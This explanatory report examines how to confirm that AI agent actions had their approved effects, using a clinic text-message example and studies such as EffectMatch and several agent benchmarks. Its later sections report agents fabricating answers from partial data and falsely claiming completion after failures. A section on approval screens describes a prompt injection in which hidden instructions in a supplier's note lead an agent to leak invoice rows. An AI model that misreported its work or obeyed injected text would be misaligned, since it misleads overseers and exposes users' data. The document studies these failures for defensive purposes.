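5. Every 15 minutes, a separate program lists open expectations that are past their deadlines. It then checks the booking or asks the provider for the text's current status, because the callback itself may have got lost.
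6. The program marks each overdue item as confirmed, failed or uncertain, and sends the failed and uncertain ones to a person.
7. Once a day, the program compares in the other direction and lists messages and booking changes that match no approval.

At the clinic, the software saves two expected events on Thursday at 10:02. By 10:15, the diary should show patient 2087 on Monday at 15:00 and no longer on Tuesday. By 14:00, the provider should report one text as delivered. At 10:15 the program checks the diary and confirms the booking. At 14:00 the text's last event is still "sent". The program queries the provider, gets the same status, and marks the text as uncertain, because some phone networks never return a receipt. The coordinator sees this on Thursday afternoon and has until Monday at 15:00 to phone the patient. Without the expected event, she would probably have found out about the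 problem only when the patient didn't turn up.

The daily reverse comparison could catch the automatic cancellation message, since no approval mentions it. But if the booking system sends its texts through a different company, they won't be on the list the clinic gets from its own provider.

A shorter deadline leaves more time to reach the patient but causes more false alarms. Suppose the clinic sends 100 texts a day and all of them eventually produce receipts, 85% within an hour and 97% within four hours. A one-hour deadline would wrongly flag about 15 texts a day, and a four-hour deadline about three. Four hours is better for an appointment next week but too long for one this afternoon. The clinic can set each deadline early enough for someone to reach the patient before the appointment, and accept more false alarms when time is short.

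The reconciliation program can also fail silently. If it stops running, the overdue list stays empty, just as it would on a day when every text arrived. The list should therefore show when the program last ran and how many expectations it checked.

### What a linked record can't prove

Suppose the patient phones on Thursday morning and a receptionist moves the appointment to Monday by hand. A minute later the tool requests the same change from the booking system, which returns success because the appointment is already there. The record links the coordinator's approval to a Monday booking that the receptionist made. A span's parent shows which step started the span, and a shared identifier shows that two records belong to the same execution, but neither proves that the execution caused the state somebody later finds.

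The inference is weaker still when software has to work out the connections from logs. *AgentTrails* (2026) uses time-ordered logs to reconstruct which steps depended on which, and reports that no benchmark with known correct answers exists for judging such reconstructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a system, PCAS, that instead records each dependency as the step runs. These records are better evidence than guesses from the order of events, but they would still miss the receptionist, who never used the agent.

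A linked record can also be incomplete without any sign of it. If nobody added tracing to the program that sends cancellation messages, the trace shows no gap where that program's span should be. Making the record tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, doesn't reveal the missing span. As *K-Dense BYOK* points out, a later match with its records proves only that nothing has changed since the software took them. The records still omit any effect the software never observed, so checking for extra effects requires looking at the affected systems as well as the trace.

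### Storage and privacy

At 100 actions a day and 2 kilobytes each, the record in the table would take up only about 73 megabytes a year. The agent's conversations with the model are much larger and often contain personal details, so OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

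*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* mentions saving space another way, by keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. That works for the agent's conversations, but dropping the expected events as well would be a mistake, because an organisation may well class an appointment text as low-risk, and that sort of message gets lost without anyone noticing.

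W3C forbids personal information in trace headers because they pass to every service along the route. The clinic can put random identifiers in the headers and keep the patient's number and the wording of the text in its own restricted records. The delivery callbacks may include the patient's phone number, which the clinic can remove once it has matched the event.

Deleting records early protects privacy but can make it impossible to trace a late delivery event to its approval. An email can take five days to bounce, so a clinic that deletes its message numbers after three days couldn't match some bounces to an approval. The minimum retention period for these numbers is the longest delay the channel allows plus enough time to investigate, though legal rules on logs may require longer. The full trace can usually be deleted much sooner.

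## Comparing the approved outcome with the actual one

Linked records show what an action did. To check the result, software also needs the approved outcome in a form it can compare with the actual one. EffectMatch, the system from Zhang and colleagues, uses this comparison to decide whether to make the changes permanent and whether later work may start.

### Invoice 4711

In the paper's main example, an agent handles invoice 4711, and the application approves a single change to its status. The approved outcome, *A*, therefore has one item:

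*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

The database also has a trigger that adds a notification when the invoice changes. Nobody approved the notification, so the actual outcome, *E*, has one item too many:

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}

The lists count repeats, so two identical notifications would differ from one.

The comparison works only if nothing is missing from *E*. Zhang and colleagues call *E* complete if it includes, in enough detail, every change the execution made within a stated boundary, and if evidence ties each change to this execution. The boundary is the set of tables and other routes that EffectMatch monitors. If *E* is complete, the verdict is "exact" when *E* equals *A* and "diverged" when it differs, as it does for invoice 4711. If EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete, the verdict is "indeterminate", even if every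 change observed so far matches.

Somebody has to choose in advance how detailed the comparison will be. Counting the writes to each table can reveal the extra notification, but it can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one customer's name. In one test task, a customer cancels an unshipped phone case and should get 35 back. The researchers changed the refund to 36, and only comparing the values could catch that.

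The application fixes *A* before the action runs, and EffectMatch collects *E* from the database, so the agent supplies neither list. If the agent derived *A* from its own call, a wrong call would produce a wrong *A* that still matched *E*.

### From approval to saved decision

For a database, the process has seven steps:

1. The application signs the approved outcome together with the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and an identifier for this one execution.
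2. Before anything changes, EffectMatch checks that these details still hold and marks the approval as used. If someone has blocked the vendor since the approval, the check fails.
3. EffectMatch lists the routes by which the agent's database account could cause a lasting change. It must watch or block every route, and it refuses to run the action if it can do neither for one of them.
4. It runs the command inside a database transaction and keeps the transaction open. The invoice update and the notification now exist provisionally, and the database can still discard both. EffectMatch also forces delayed triggers to run at this point, so that their writes appear in *E*.
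5. It compares *E* with *A*.
6. If they match, it issues a permit for exactly the changes it checked, repeats the check of the routes, and commits. For invoice 4711 they don't match, so it discards both writes, and the invoice stays "pending".
7. It saves the decision where later programs can read it.

Step 2 marks the approval as used, which prevents a retry from using it again. If the program crashes right after that, the approval stays used, and another attempt needs a new one.

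Step 2 also removes the need to rely on the agent to notice that an approval is out of date. In the study of temporary authority, Santos-Grueiro gave five models the authorisation rule in their instructions. When the models received timely notice of a change, three of them avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by reading the current data.

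The saved decision matters because the command returned success inside the open transaction. A later program that read only that result could start the bookkeeping that depends on the payment. In the paper's example, two programs that started after the first one had stopped both read the saved rejection, and the bookkeeping didn't begin. EffectMatch also blocks later work if it finds no saved decision. In one test, the researchers stopped the program 90 times between saving the correct business data and saving the decision. All 90 results were correct but still had to wait for someone to reconcile them.

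### Outside services

Holding changes back requires control over when they become permanent. Zhang and colleagues sort backends, the systems that carry out the agent's requests, into three classes by how much of this control they offer.

A "promotable" backend lets EffectMatch inspect changes and then commit those same changes. Examples include databases with transactions and services that let a program save a draft and publish it later. If the changes don't match what was approved, EffectMatch can reject them before committing them.

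A "mediated" backend offers no draft, but EffectMatch controls the only credentials that can reach it. EffectMatch builds each request itself from the approved outcome, so the agent can't add an unapproved field. The backend must detect repeated requests so that a retry doesn't repeat the effect. EffectMatch reads the result back afterwards.

With an "opaque" backend, EffectMatch can only limit the requests that pass through it and look at whatever evidence the service provides later. Most message providers would probably be opaque or mediated for a clinic, since a clinic can't ask one to send a text provisionally.

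With a mediated or opaque backend, the service has usually made its change permanent before EffectMatch can compare anything. The verdict can stop the next step, but it can't undo a change such as a sent text message. Correcting the effect is a new action that needs its own approval.

In a test on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, the researchers changed the title of an issue, a kind of task entry, after EffectMatch's request had gone through. EffectMatch detected the changed title in all 40 runs and blocked the next step. But its only evidence came from rereading the issue, so it couldn't identify who had changed the title. It also left the new title in place.

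Some outside services can prevent a mismatch if the request includes a condition. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a developer who approves merging one version of some code before someone adds a newer version. GitHub's interface can refuse the merge if the version has changed. The agent tool Santos-Grueiro tested had no way to pass that condition on, and in a controlled run it merged a version that nobody had reviewed. Rereading the version before merging doesn't solve this, because it can change after the last read.

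### What the tests found

The main test used twelve tasks from a public benchmark of shopping, customer-support and travel work. Zhang and colleagues first worked out the approved outcome of each task from the customer's request, the starting data and the business rules. They then ran each task cleanly and with four planted faults: a missing write, a repeated write, an altered value and an extra change to another field.

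EffectMatch saved all 36 clean runs and rejected all 117 runs whose result differed from the approved outcome. A simpler safeguard, which discards the work whenever a tool reports an error, accepted all 117. The 117 runs cover 39 combinations of task and fault, each run three times with the same calls, so 39 is a better measure of how varied the test was.

Comparing results also avoided some false alarms. Of the 36 runs with a repeated write, 27 still ended in the approved state. For example, setting a status to "cancelled" twice has the same result as setting it once. EffectMatch accepted all 27 runs, while the simpler safeguard blocked 12 of them.

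A larger test covered 206 tasks, with three runs of each task for every type of fault. Leaving out a write produced a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, and repeating a write produced one in 138 of 618. EffectMatch stopped every wrong result and kept all 618 clean runs. This is weaker evidence than the twelve-task test because the targets were saved results from an earlier clean run of each task. If an earlier run had done its task wrongly, EffectMatch would have enforced the wrong result. The test shows that EffectMatch enforces the target it receives, but it did not test whether anyone can write good targets for 206 tasks.

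The tests also included three database tasks in which triggers altered the result but not the submitted command. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs. A rule that inspected only the command accepted all 27, although it rejected nine commands that explicitly specified an unapproved write.

To find out which parts of EffectMatch were necessary, they removed one at a time:

| Part removed | Result |
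|---|---|
| Comparison of *A* and *E* | All 117 wrong results on business tasks and all 27 on database tasks became permanent |
| The extra write's entry in *E* | The extra write became permanent in 20 of 20 runs |
| One-use approval | A replayed approval caused a duplicate effect in 20 of 20 runs |
| Link between the permit and the checked changes | A permit for "paid" committed "cancelled" in 20 of 20 runs |
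| Saved decision | Dependent work went ahead in 20 of 20 runs |

The second row matters most to anyone who wants to build a similar system. The comparison still returned a match because it included no information about the extra write.

EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds across 18 tasks, excluding calls to the model and to remote services. This made the local work, which had taken less than a millisecond, about four times slower. On a real database, checking the routes twice added about 15 milliseconds. Both delays are much shorter than the seconds an agent often spends waiting for its model.

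The results don't show how many failures EffectMatch would catch in a working business. The team that built the system also evaluated it, using faults they planted themselves and business tasks that ran on local simulators. They wrote the approved outcomes for the twelve tasks by hand and chose requests that had one clear answer. They could support three of the 21 database tasks in another benchmark. They also ran 108 trials with live agents, but every agent produced the correct result before the check, so those trials couldn't show whether EffectMatch catches an agent's own mistakes.

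Specifying the approved outcome is probably the hardest part in practice. Moving one patient's appointment is easy to specify because it involves only one patient, two times and one text. An instruction like "Sort out Tuesday's diary" has many acceptable results, so somebody would have to turn it into specific changes before the actual outcome could be compared with it. A clinic that can specify the approved outcome may not need all of EffectMatch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction could also reject the extra notification, if it had the same approved outcome and access to all the changes.

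### The argument from 38 pairs

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a more careful approver could not catch these problems beforehand, so the outcome also has to be checked after execution. They prepared 38 pairs of executions. In each pair, the information available before execution was identical, but one execution was clean and the other had a hidden effect.

An approver who sees identical information has no basis for treating the two executions differently. If the approver allows *x* of the 38 clean executions, the hidden effects in the same *x* pairs also get through, so the approver can stop at most 38 − *x* of them. Stopping all 38 hidden effects therefore requires refusing all 38 clean runs. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it allowed 8 and refused or escalated the other 30. It therefore stopped 30 hidden effects, the most it could stop after allowing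 8. A comparison after execution could allow all 38 clean runs and stop all 38 hidden effects.

*Cordon* (2026), which presents another system for holding back an agent's effects, states the principle more generally. If a valid history and an invalid one look the same to a safeguard, the safeguard can't reliably decide which effects to allow. This also applies to a person, so escalating the 30 cases to the coordinator wouldn't help if she saw the same information as the model.

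The logic is sound, but the researchers chose what the approver could see. A list of triggers on the approval screen would distinguish a database that has a trigger from one that doesn't. EffectMatch itself reads the triggers before it runs anything. Someone could also run the action on a copy of the database and show the coordinator the result. The equal numbers of clean and faulty cases are also artificial. If one action in a thousand has a hidden effect, an approver who accepts everything is right 999 times, and whether a comparison is worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining action does.

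For a database, EffectMatch compares the changes after the command has run but before they become permanent. In principle, the coordinator could review the held changes herself and approve those. But EffectMatch locks every database table it monitors until it commits or discards the changes, so if she went to lunch with an approval open, her colleagues could be unable to book anyone.

An approval screen can't show differences that don't exist yet. On Thursday at 10:02, the coordinator would have no way to tell a text that will arrive from one that a phone network will lose an hour later. For failures like this, the 38-pair argument holds no matter how good the approval screen is.

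### Checking the action first

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) argues for lightweight, automatic checks before an action takes effect. Each check either allows the action or rejects it with a reason the agent can use. If a check rejects a valid action, the agent has to try again, whereas a silent failure may go unnoticed until much later.

One experiment tested the check on 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) for 482 different programs. About a fifth were valid, and Althoubi had made the rest invalid, for example by naming a program that didn't exist. The full check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Two of its parts, which test whether the command is well formed and whether the program exists, caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting any valid ones. The third part looks up a command's options in the program's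 help text, and it caused all the false alarms because help texts are often incomplete. When the check abstained on the most ambiguous kind of option, it rejected only 7.0% of the valid commands and caught just as many invalid ones.

The other experiment is more relevant to silent failures. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 code files and slightly changed each file, as might happen between an agent reading it and editing it. When edits specified their location by line number, moving the code by one line made 99.1% of them land in the wrong place without an error. When edits quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match, none landed in the wrong place, because the software rejected any edit without a unique match. A stricter tool that combined these ideas made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to the changed files, compared with 98% for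 the loosest form of matching.

The clinic can use the same idea. The instruction "Move the third appointment on Tuesday" will move the wrong patient if someone adds an earlier appointment that day. A safer instruction is "Move patient 2087 from Tuesday 10:00 to Monday 15:00". If the tool checks the old time first, it makes no change when patient 2087 no longer has a Tuesday appointment.

Althoubi also argues that rollback can't catch silent failures, because it starts only when the software detects an error. This is true of ordinary error handling, and the simpler safeguard in the EffectMatch tests failed this way. But EffectMatch rolls back when the result differs from the approved outcome, even if there is no error.

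The errors in both experiments were artificial. Althoubi tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, and all of them were valid, so the experiments can't show how often agents make these mistakes. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of coding agents and found that recovering from an invalid action, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, took a median of three extra steps. Its advance check gave agents enough information to correct more than 95% of such actions, and in a live test on 79 tasks it cut running time by 15.8%. Agents would have discovered many of these errors anyway, so the check mostly saves time.

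Althoubi says that the method checks whether an action can run as written, not whether a valid action will have the right effect. The method also assumes that the software will run the action as checked, but *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption often fails. The study examined 47,828 shell calls that developers' agents had made during ordinary work on Windows computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes its commands through several layers of software, any of which can alter them. In one example, `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`, without its quotation marks.

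Claude Code's main command tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, special characters or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. These figures come from six developers at one company, so they may not hold elsewhere, but nobody planted the faults. Checking the call before it was altered would not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues built a repair that sends the call in a form the faulty layer can't alter, or blocks it. In their tests, the repair recovered 79.2% of the failures in which software had changed the call.

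### Showing approvers the consequences

Giving the person better information can also improve approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends previewing what an action will touch and change. It presents the idea that such previews improve decisions as a hypothesis for others to test. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

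*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. An ordinary approval screen gives the user no reason to refuse, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless.

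The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons states the combined consequence, that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each part of that sentence links to the events behind it, as recorded by software separate from the agent.

Eighty volunteers used one of four screens, 20 people per screen, and each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

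| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

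Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the effect of organising those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 on each screen. Even on the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they might well pay less attention in a real office, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

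The software behind the screen did better when it could block actions by itself. It detected 89.2% of 120 staged violations. With one of the two agents tested, blocking reduced the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 of 120 to 6 of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Like EffectMatch, the software gives a separate verdict, "unknown", when evidence is missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a statement of what is missing, which seems a better use of the coordinator's time than asking her to approve everything.

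This design mainly prevents bad approvals. EffectMatch would do nothing about the invoice rows if someone had approved sending report.csv, since the actual outcome would match the approved one exactly. Conversely, the consequence screen works from the agent's recorded steps and the pending call, and it has no way to know what a phone network will do next. The clinic's possible failures divide up as follows:

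| Failure | Check of the call beforehand | Consequences on the approval screen | Comparison of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call names an appointment that doesn't exist | Catches it | May reveal it | Finds the requested change missing |
| An attachment contains data the patient asked to keep private | Misses it | Can reveal it, if the software recorded how the agent made the file | Misses it, if the coordinator approved the attachment |
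| Software changes 3pm to 5pm after the check | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if the comparison includes the hour |
| The booking system adds a cancellation message | Misses it, unless someone has listed the rule | Misses it, unless someone has listed the rule | Catches it, if the boundary includes outgoing messages |
| A phone network loses the text | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, if the boundary ends at the queue |

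### An exact match on a queued text

The last row applies to the clinic's original problem. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss text messages that get lost after a commit, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Suppose the clinic's booking system puts outgoing texts in a database table, and a separate program sends them. The clinic sets EffectMatch's boundary around the diary and that table. The coordinator approves:

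*A* = {patient 2087: Tuesday 10:00 → Monday 15:00; one new text in the queue}

The tool makes those two changes and no others. *E* is complete and equal to *A*, so the verdict is "exact". The separate program then sends the text, the phone network loses it, and the patient comes on Tuesday. The verdict is still correct, because *E* only has to be complete within the boundary, which ends at the queue.

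Adding delivery to the approved outcome doesn't help while EffectMatch is holding the changes. Other programs can't read a new database row until the transaction commits, so if EffectMatch waited for delivery before committing, it would wait forever because the sending program couldn't pick up the text.

The clinic could run a second comparison after the commit, using the provider's status for the text. The verdict depends on which status the clinic writes into *A*. According to Twilio's *What do the SMS statuses mean*, "sent" means only that a partner network has accepted the message, so a comparison that expects "sent" can return an exact match for a text that never arrives. If the clinic expects "delivered", the verdict is indeterminate until a receipt comes, and it remains indeterminate if the network doesn't return receipts.

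An empty queue doesn't prove that work has finished. Santos-Grueiro found that NATS, a messaging system, can report no stored or waiting messages while work it has already handed out can still publish new ones. His first model of withdrawing a permission in Kafka, another messaging system, ended too early, when every server had applied the change but a request that had already passed its permission check could still write data. He concludes that a correct proof can end before the point where the effect happens.

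The clinic should therefore record what each verdict covers and when the check was made, for example "exact for the diary and the outgoing queue, Thursday 10:02". The agent can go on to work that depends only on the booking. Delivery of the text is still expected but unconfirmed, and it has its own deadline. Work that depends on the patient knowing about Monday has to wait for separate evidence that the patient knows.

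## Checking delivery from the agent's side

If the agent relies on the tool's reply, it will tell the coordinator that the patient knows about Monday. To check whether the action worked, it needs a postcondition, which is a statement about the state of the world that must be true if it did. The check has four steps:

1. Before the tool runs, the application saves the postcondition.
2. After the tool returns, the agent looks for evidence somewhere other than the tool's reply.
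3. The agent keeps looking until updates have had time to appear.
4. It returns true, false or unknown.

### A postcondition for the moved appointment

"A message record exists" is a tempting postcondition because the clinic's own database can confirm it at once. But a lost text leaves a record too. Stricter versions rule out more failures, though none of them rules out every failure:

| Postcondition | It can still be true when |
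|---|---|
| A message record exists for patient 2087 | The record belongs to last month's reminder |
| A message record exists for run-5531 | The text is stuck in the clinic's queue |
| The provider has accepted the text for run-5531 | A phone network loses the text |
| The provider reports that text as delivered | The text gives the wrong hour, or the number now belongs to someone else |
| The provider reports delivery of the approved wording to a number the patient recently confirmed | The patient hasn't read the text |

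The last version is about as much as software can check unless the patient replies. The clinic also needs to check the booking and rule out extra messages, so its full postcondition for Thursday at 14:00 could have three parts:

- *B*: the diary shows patient 2087 on Monday at 15:00 and no longer on Tuesday at 10:00.
- *D*: the provider reports delivery of the approved wording to the patient's confirmed number.
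- *N*: no other text about this appointment has gone to the patient.

The whole postcondition is true if all three parts are true, false if any part is false, and unknown otherwise. At 10:15, *B* is true, *D* is unknown because the text's last status is "sent", and *N* is unknown because another text could still go out. The whole postcondition is therefore unknown. The agent should report the parts separately so that the coordinator can see that the booking is fine.

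If the check could return only true or false, the developer would have to count "sent" as one or the other. True would make a lost text look like a success, while false could make the agent send a duplicate to someone who already received the text. The result should also be unknown when the check fails. If the provider's system is down and the clinic's code treats the failed lookup as an empty list, the agent will wrongly conclude that no text exists.

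The application should save the postcondition in advance, as EffectMatch does with the approved outcome, because an agent that writes its own test afterwards could write one that the current state already passes.

### Where to look and how long to wait

The evidence should come from a source that the tool's mistake can't have affected. OpenClaw's transcript contained replies that nobody had received, so an agent that checked the transcript would have wrongly concluded that they were delivered. The clinic's agent can read the booking from the diary through a separate read-only account and get the text message's delivery status from the provider.

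The agent may first read an outdated copy of the diary, which Mansoor and colleagues call a stale read. If the diary still shows Tuesday, the agent could read it again after 2, 4 and 8 seconds, stopping as soon as Monday appears. It should return false only if the diary still shows Tuesday after the longest normal delay for that system. Some databases make this easier by numbering each version of a record. If the change created version 58 and the agent reads version 57, it has an old copy and shouldn't conclude anything from it.

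Part *N* needs a different approach because "No other text has gone out" is true at the start and may become false later. The agent can't stop at the first check that finds no extra texts, since the booking system might send its automatic cancellation message ten minutes after the change. Somebody has to choose how long to watch for extra messages, and the result stays unknown until that time is up.

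The agent can confirm the booking, report the delivery status as unknown, and stop before 14:00. The reconciliation program can do the later checks.

Explicit checks make agents' final claims more accurate. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how tool design affects agents, includes tools that report success when the requested change is missing and tools that report failure when it is already there. Checking whether the requested change was in place reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs (95% interval 18 to 38). In 27 pairs where a tool made only part of a change but overstated what it had done, final claims improved by 52 points, although the interval was wide (26 to 78). The benefit depended on the model, which the paper attributes to models' own behaviour partly substituting for an explicit check.

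### The end-to-end argument

Making every step reliable and trusting the confirmations along the way is not enough to ensure delivery. The classic argument for this comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a paper by Saltzer, Reed and Clark from the early days of computer networks. They consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A perfect network would not lose or change any part of the file, but the disk could still misread it, software on either computer could garble it, or either computer could crash halfway.

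Their solution is to check the finished copy. Computer B reads the file back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short value that almost certainly changes if the contents do. B sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the original file's checksum and treats the transfer as complete only if they match. Otherwise, A can start again. This postcondition check works whichever step caused the damage, because it uses the file now on B's disk.

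The general argument is that some functions, such as reliable delivery, can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends. A network at M.I.T. checked each packet as it travelled between gateways, the computers that linked the local networks, so programmers there assumed that their files were safe. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were damaged. The checks between gateways did not detect the damage, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

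Saltzer and colleagues make the same argument about delivery receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to a computer. This was of little use to applications, because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could report that.

The clinic's delivery receipt is like the ARPANET's acknowledgement. Because the message is for a person, the nearest thing to "I did it" is a reply from the patient, so the text could end with "Reply YES to confirm Monday at 3pm". A "YES" would be much better evidence than any delivery status. Plenty of people read such texts without answering, so no reply would leave the result unknown. The clinic could then phone the patients for whom a missed visit would matter most.

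Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for the earlier checks. Suppose a network loses one message in 100 and has no way to resend it. A file that takes 100 messages would arrive complete only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that takes 500 would arrive complete less than 1% of the time. Resending the whole file after every failure would be very slow, so it makes sense for the network to resend lost messages itself. In the same way, a provider that resends lost texts leaves the clinic with fewer patients to phone, though the clinic still has to find out which ones.

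They also allow an exception: the sender may not need a separate confirmation if the receiving computer takes responsibility for making sure that the application acts on the message. An email server takes on this kind of responsibility when it accepts a message. But the exception may not hold if the final recipient can fail or refuse to act on the message, as a patient can by not reading an email.

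### What agents report when their data are faulty

An agent could notice and report a problem without any formal postcondition. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how often agents do this. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks with known correct answers and eight tools for working with files, databases and a local web server. They planted nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database, a refused permission or a result with half its rows missing. They gave the tasks to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

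The agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 45.6% of those runs. In 37.1% they failed honestly, for example by reporting that the data were unavailable. In the remaining 17.3% they confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the smaller Llama model. In one example, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750, because it had received only half of the rows and added those up.

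Agents fabricated most often when they received partial data, in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused permission, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. To test whether the content of the faulty result caused the difference, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

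The agents mostly failed to notice the problem. Faults that returned partial or malformed data took effect in 609 runs, and in 554 of them the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data as valid and builds its answer on them. They also argue that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so neither explains much by itself.

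Most of these tasks test answers built on faulty data, which is a different problem from a lost text. The provider's reply at the clinic was complete and accurate, but the agent drew too strong a conclusion from it. The four models were also not the strongest available in 2026, so the percentages may be too high for a clinic that uses a stronger model.

### Claiming success after an error

Agents can also misreport errors they receive. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false state report" for cases where a tool returns a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown outcome, and the agent reports the action as complete. In one example, an email tool fails because the recipient's address is invalid, and the agent tells the user that it has sent the email. In another, only three of five files upload, and the agent says that all five did. The paper has a separate category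 for agents that carry on without making a false claim, such as one that arranges a shipment even though the payment request timed out.

HINTBench contains 596 records of agents' work and tests whether models can find the errors in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found and correctly categorised 47.4% of errors about the state of the work, and GPT-5.5 24.1%. Trained people did this for 81% of errors across all categories. The benchmark can't show how common false reports are, because Wang and colleagues generated 536 records artificially and reconstructed the other 60 from patterns in office agents' work.

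*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a very different job, controlling simulated robot arms in 30 tasks such as standing dominoes in a row. It used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra. Each agent decided for itself when it had finished, and a separate program judged the result. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. Most of the agents' completion claims were correct, but 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

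Many of these failures were visible to the agent. Bai and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the last images each agent had received before claiming completion, without the rest of the agent's history. On the 23 tasks where such images can show the result, GPT-6 Astra recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it confirmed more than 95% of the true ones. Codex ran on the same model, so weaker vision can't explain its failures. In one episode, Codex wrote that a domino had fallen over and still declared the task complete. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

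Checking each movement separately didn't solve the problem. The researchers added checks on whether the agent had grasped and placed each object successfully, and these agreed with human judgements 88.6% of the time. When the agent received reports of failed movements, it still claimed to have completed 81.2% of failed episodes, down from 87.5%, a difference of one episode in 16. Automatic corrections rescued only 2 of 32 failed grasps. An agent can also pick up and place every domino successfully and still leave a gap that stops the chain.

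None of these percentages can predict how often a clinic's agent will misreport a text. A robot has to judge a scene from imperfect cameras, while a clinic's agent can check the exact time of an appointment in the diary. Advani's study is closer to office work because it includes AppWorld, a benchmark of email, calendar, payment and shopping tasks. In that benchmark, agents that had explicitly reported a result claimed success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures (75.8%), but they used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

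Checks on single actions can't replace a check on the whole task, and this lesson from the robots seems to apply to the clinic too. The booking call and the text call can both succeed while the patient knows nothing about Monday. The fresh judge's success with the robots transfers less well, because it depended on the fallen domino being in the picture, and no record at the clinic shows the patient's phone.

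### The same agent, a second model or fixed code

The agent that did the work can check it with little extra effort, because it already has the task and access to the tools. It may need an explicit instruction to look again, and general encouragement to be honest is not a good substitute. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value, which reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Letting the agent reason before it acts seems to help, since fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers removed this step.

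The agent's account can mislead a second model, even though that model didn't produce it. Advani asked five models to judge customer-service runs, using several prompts, and measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no model scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that contained confident phrases, whether or not the action had worked. Bai and colleagues' judge did much better with images of the result, which suggests that a second model should look at the diary itself as well as the agent's account of it.

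Fixed code gives the same answer every time, and confident wording doesn't affect it, but it checks only what it was programmed to check. Kaynar and colleagues combined code with a second model in a system they call the Monitor. An early version asked the model whether each final answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers this check rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong, so it did almost as much harm as good.

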